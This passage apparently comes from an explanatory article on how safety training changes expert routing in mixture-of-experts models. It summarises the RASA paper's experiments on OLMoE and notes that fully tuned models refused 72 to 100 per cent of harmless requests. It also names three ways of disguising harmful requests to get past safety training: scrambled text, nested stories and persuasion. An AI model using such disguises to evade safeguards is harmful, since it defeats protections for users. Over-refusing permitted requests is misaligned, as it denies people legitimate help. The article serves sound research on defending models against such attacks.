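| Checkpoint | Router scores for A, B, C, D | Experts chosen | Jaccard index with base | KL divergence from base |
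|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned, version 1 | 2.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0 | A, C | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Tuned, version 2 | 1.0, 3.0, 0.9, 0 | A, B | 1 | 0.80 |

In version 1, the scores of B and C barely changed, but C replaced B, so the token passed through different weights. In version 2, the probabilities changed a lot, but the choice of experts didn't. This can still change the layer's output, because models usually weight each expert's output by its router probability.

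Expert overlap also needs a chance baseline. If a model uses 8 of 64 experts, two random selections of 8 share one expert on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.07. Even perfect overlap doesn't show whether training changed the experts themselves.

As with attention patterns, changing an early layer can send a token to different experts much later in the network, even if the later routers are unchanged.

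### Repairing experts or avoiding them

Safety training can make a mixture-of-experts model refuse harmful requests either by changing how the experts respond to them or by routing them to experts that already handle them safely. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* argues that training all the weights at once often relies on rerouting, which it calls an alignment shortcut. If so, the unsafe experts would remain in the model, and an unfamiliar request might still reach them.

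The researchers tested this mainly in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer that uses eight for each token. They disguised harmful requests in three ways to get around the original model's safety training, and used another model to judge the replies. To measure how much a tuned model relied on its new routing, they processed each prompt through the experts the original model had selected, then let the tuned model generate its reply with its own routing.

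| Disguise | Original model | All weights tuned | All weights tuned, original experts chosen | RASA | RASA, original experts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

*Percentage of replies judged harmless in OLMoE.*

Restoring the original routing hardly affected models trained with RASA, the paper's own method, but it undid much of the improvement in models with all weights tuned. A mismatch between the original routing and the tuned weights would be unlikely, on its own, to produce sensible harmful answers, so this is good evidence that the fully tuned models depended on their new routing.

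The gains didn't depend entirely on the changed routing. For the nested stories, tuning raised the score from 10 to 100, and restoring the original routing lowered it only to 54. The remaining gain must come from other changed weights, which could include attention heads as well as experts. As in the two-by-two comparison of attention and other weights, the missing test is the reverse one, which would combine the tuned model's routing with the original model's other weights.

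The fully tuned models are also a poor stand-in for ordinary alignment training. According to the appendix, this kind of tuning made OLMoE refuse between 72 and 100 per cent of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 17 per cent before tuning. In one setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell almost to zero. Training that does so much damage may disturb routing more than ordinary safety training would.

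RASA prevents the shortcut by training experts and routers separately:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers.
2. For each expert, subtract how often the refused requests activate it from how often the disguised ones do.
3. Select the 10 to 15 per cent of experts in each layer with the largest differences, and train only these to refuse, with the routers' weights frozen.
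4. Freeze the experts and train the routers to treat a disguised request like the plain one.

A router with frozen weights can still choose different experts, because the trained experts in earlier layers change the states it receives. According to the paper, without step 4 these changes can make the model refuse more harmless requests. With both parts, routing on disguised requests diverged from the original model's about a fifth to a ninth as much as it did after tuning all the weights.

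### Were those experts at fault?

To test whether the selected experts caused the improvement, the researchers swapped their weights between the original and RASA-trained models. Restoring these experts' original weights in the RASA-trained model reduced the share of harmless replies from 100 to 31 per cent, while restoring those of an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 92 per cent. Copying only the selected experts' new weights into the original model raised the share from 10 to 74 per cent. These weights were therefore both necessary and sufficient for most of the improvement.

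These experiments swap weights, so they support an attribution claim about RASA more directly than most of the experiments on attention heads. But the control with random experts is weaker than it looks, because RASA trains only selected experts. Many of the randomly chosen ones had never changed, so restoring their original weights does nothing.

The swaps also can't show that the selected experts caused the harmful answers. When the researchers trained randomly chosen experts instead, the model learned to resist the disguise it was trained on just as well, though it refused many more harmless requests. They see this as another case of the shortcut. The result also shows that a behaviour can be repaired in a place that didn't cause it, as in the experiment with 17 attention heads and bad medical advice. A separate method that suppresses suspect experts without retraining them raised the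 share of harmless replies by only three percentage points on each disguise in OLMoE. If a few experts were mainly responsible, suppressing them should have had a larger effect, unless the method picked the wrong ones.

The layers in which the selected experts appear depend on whether experts are selected batch by batch or from an average over batches. In each training batch, 86 to 96 per cent of the selected experts were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. When the researchers averaged the differences over all batches before selecting, the experts were spread almost evenly over the layers. The early experts' differences were large but changed from batch to batch, so they cancelled out in the average. A claim that safety-critical experts are in the early layers would therefore hold only for batch-by-batch selection.

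### Keeping the topic constant

Routers respond to a text's topic and style, so anyone comparing harmful and harmless prompts can easily mistake an effect of either for an effect of safety. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of tokens that one expert processes.

| Prompts | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry requests | 30 | 42 |
| Harmless chemistry requests | 29 | 41 |
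| Harmless cooking requests | 8 | 8 |

Tuning made the expert process more chemistry, perhaps because the training data contained a lot of it. The gap between the harmful requests and the cooking requests grew from 22 to 34 points, but the gap between the harmful requests and the harmless chemistry requests stayed at 1 point. A researcher who made only the first comparison might wrongly conclude that safety training had recruited this expert.

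The useful measure is how much tuning changes the routing gap between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Matching topics before tuning isn't enough by itself, because tuning could change the routing of a whole topic. As in comparisons of attention, both checkpoints should process exactly the same text, including the reply.

RASA's pairs keep the topic constant, because both versions of a request ask for the same thing, but one is a plain question and the other might be scrambled text or a long story. Some of the selected experts may therefore simply process unusual writing. Their concentration in the early layers within each batch would fit this, as early layers are closest to the input words. However, the experts selected for different disguises had a Jaccard index of 0.31 to 0.38, about five times what chance would give, even though scrambled text has little in common with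 a persuasive essay. Testing harmless requests disguised in the same three ways would help show whether this is so. If they activated the same experts as the harmful ones, those experts would be responding to the disguise.
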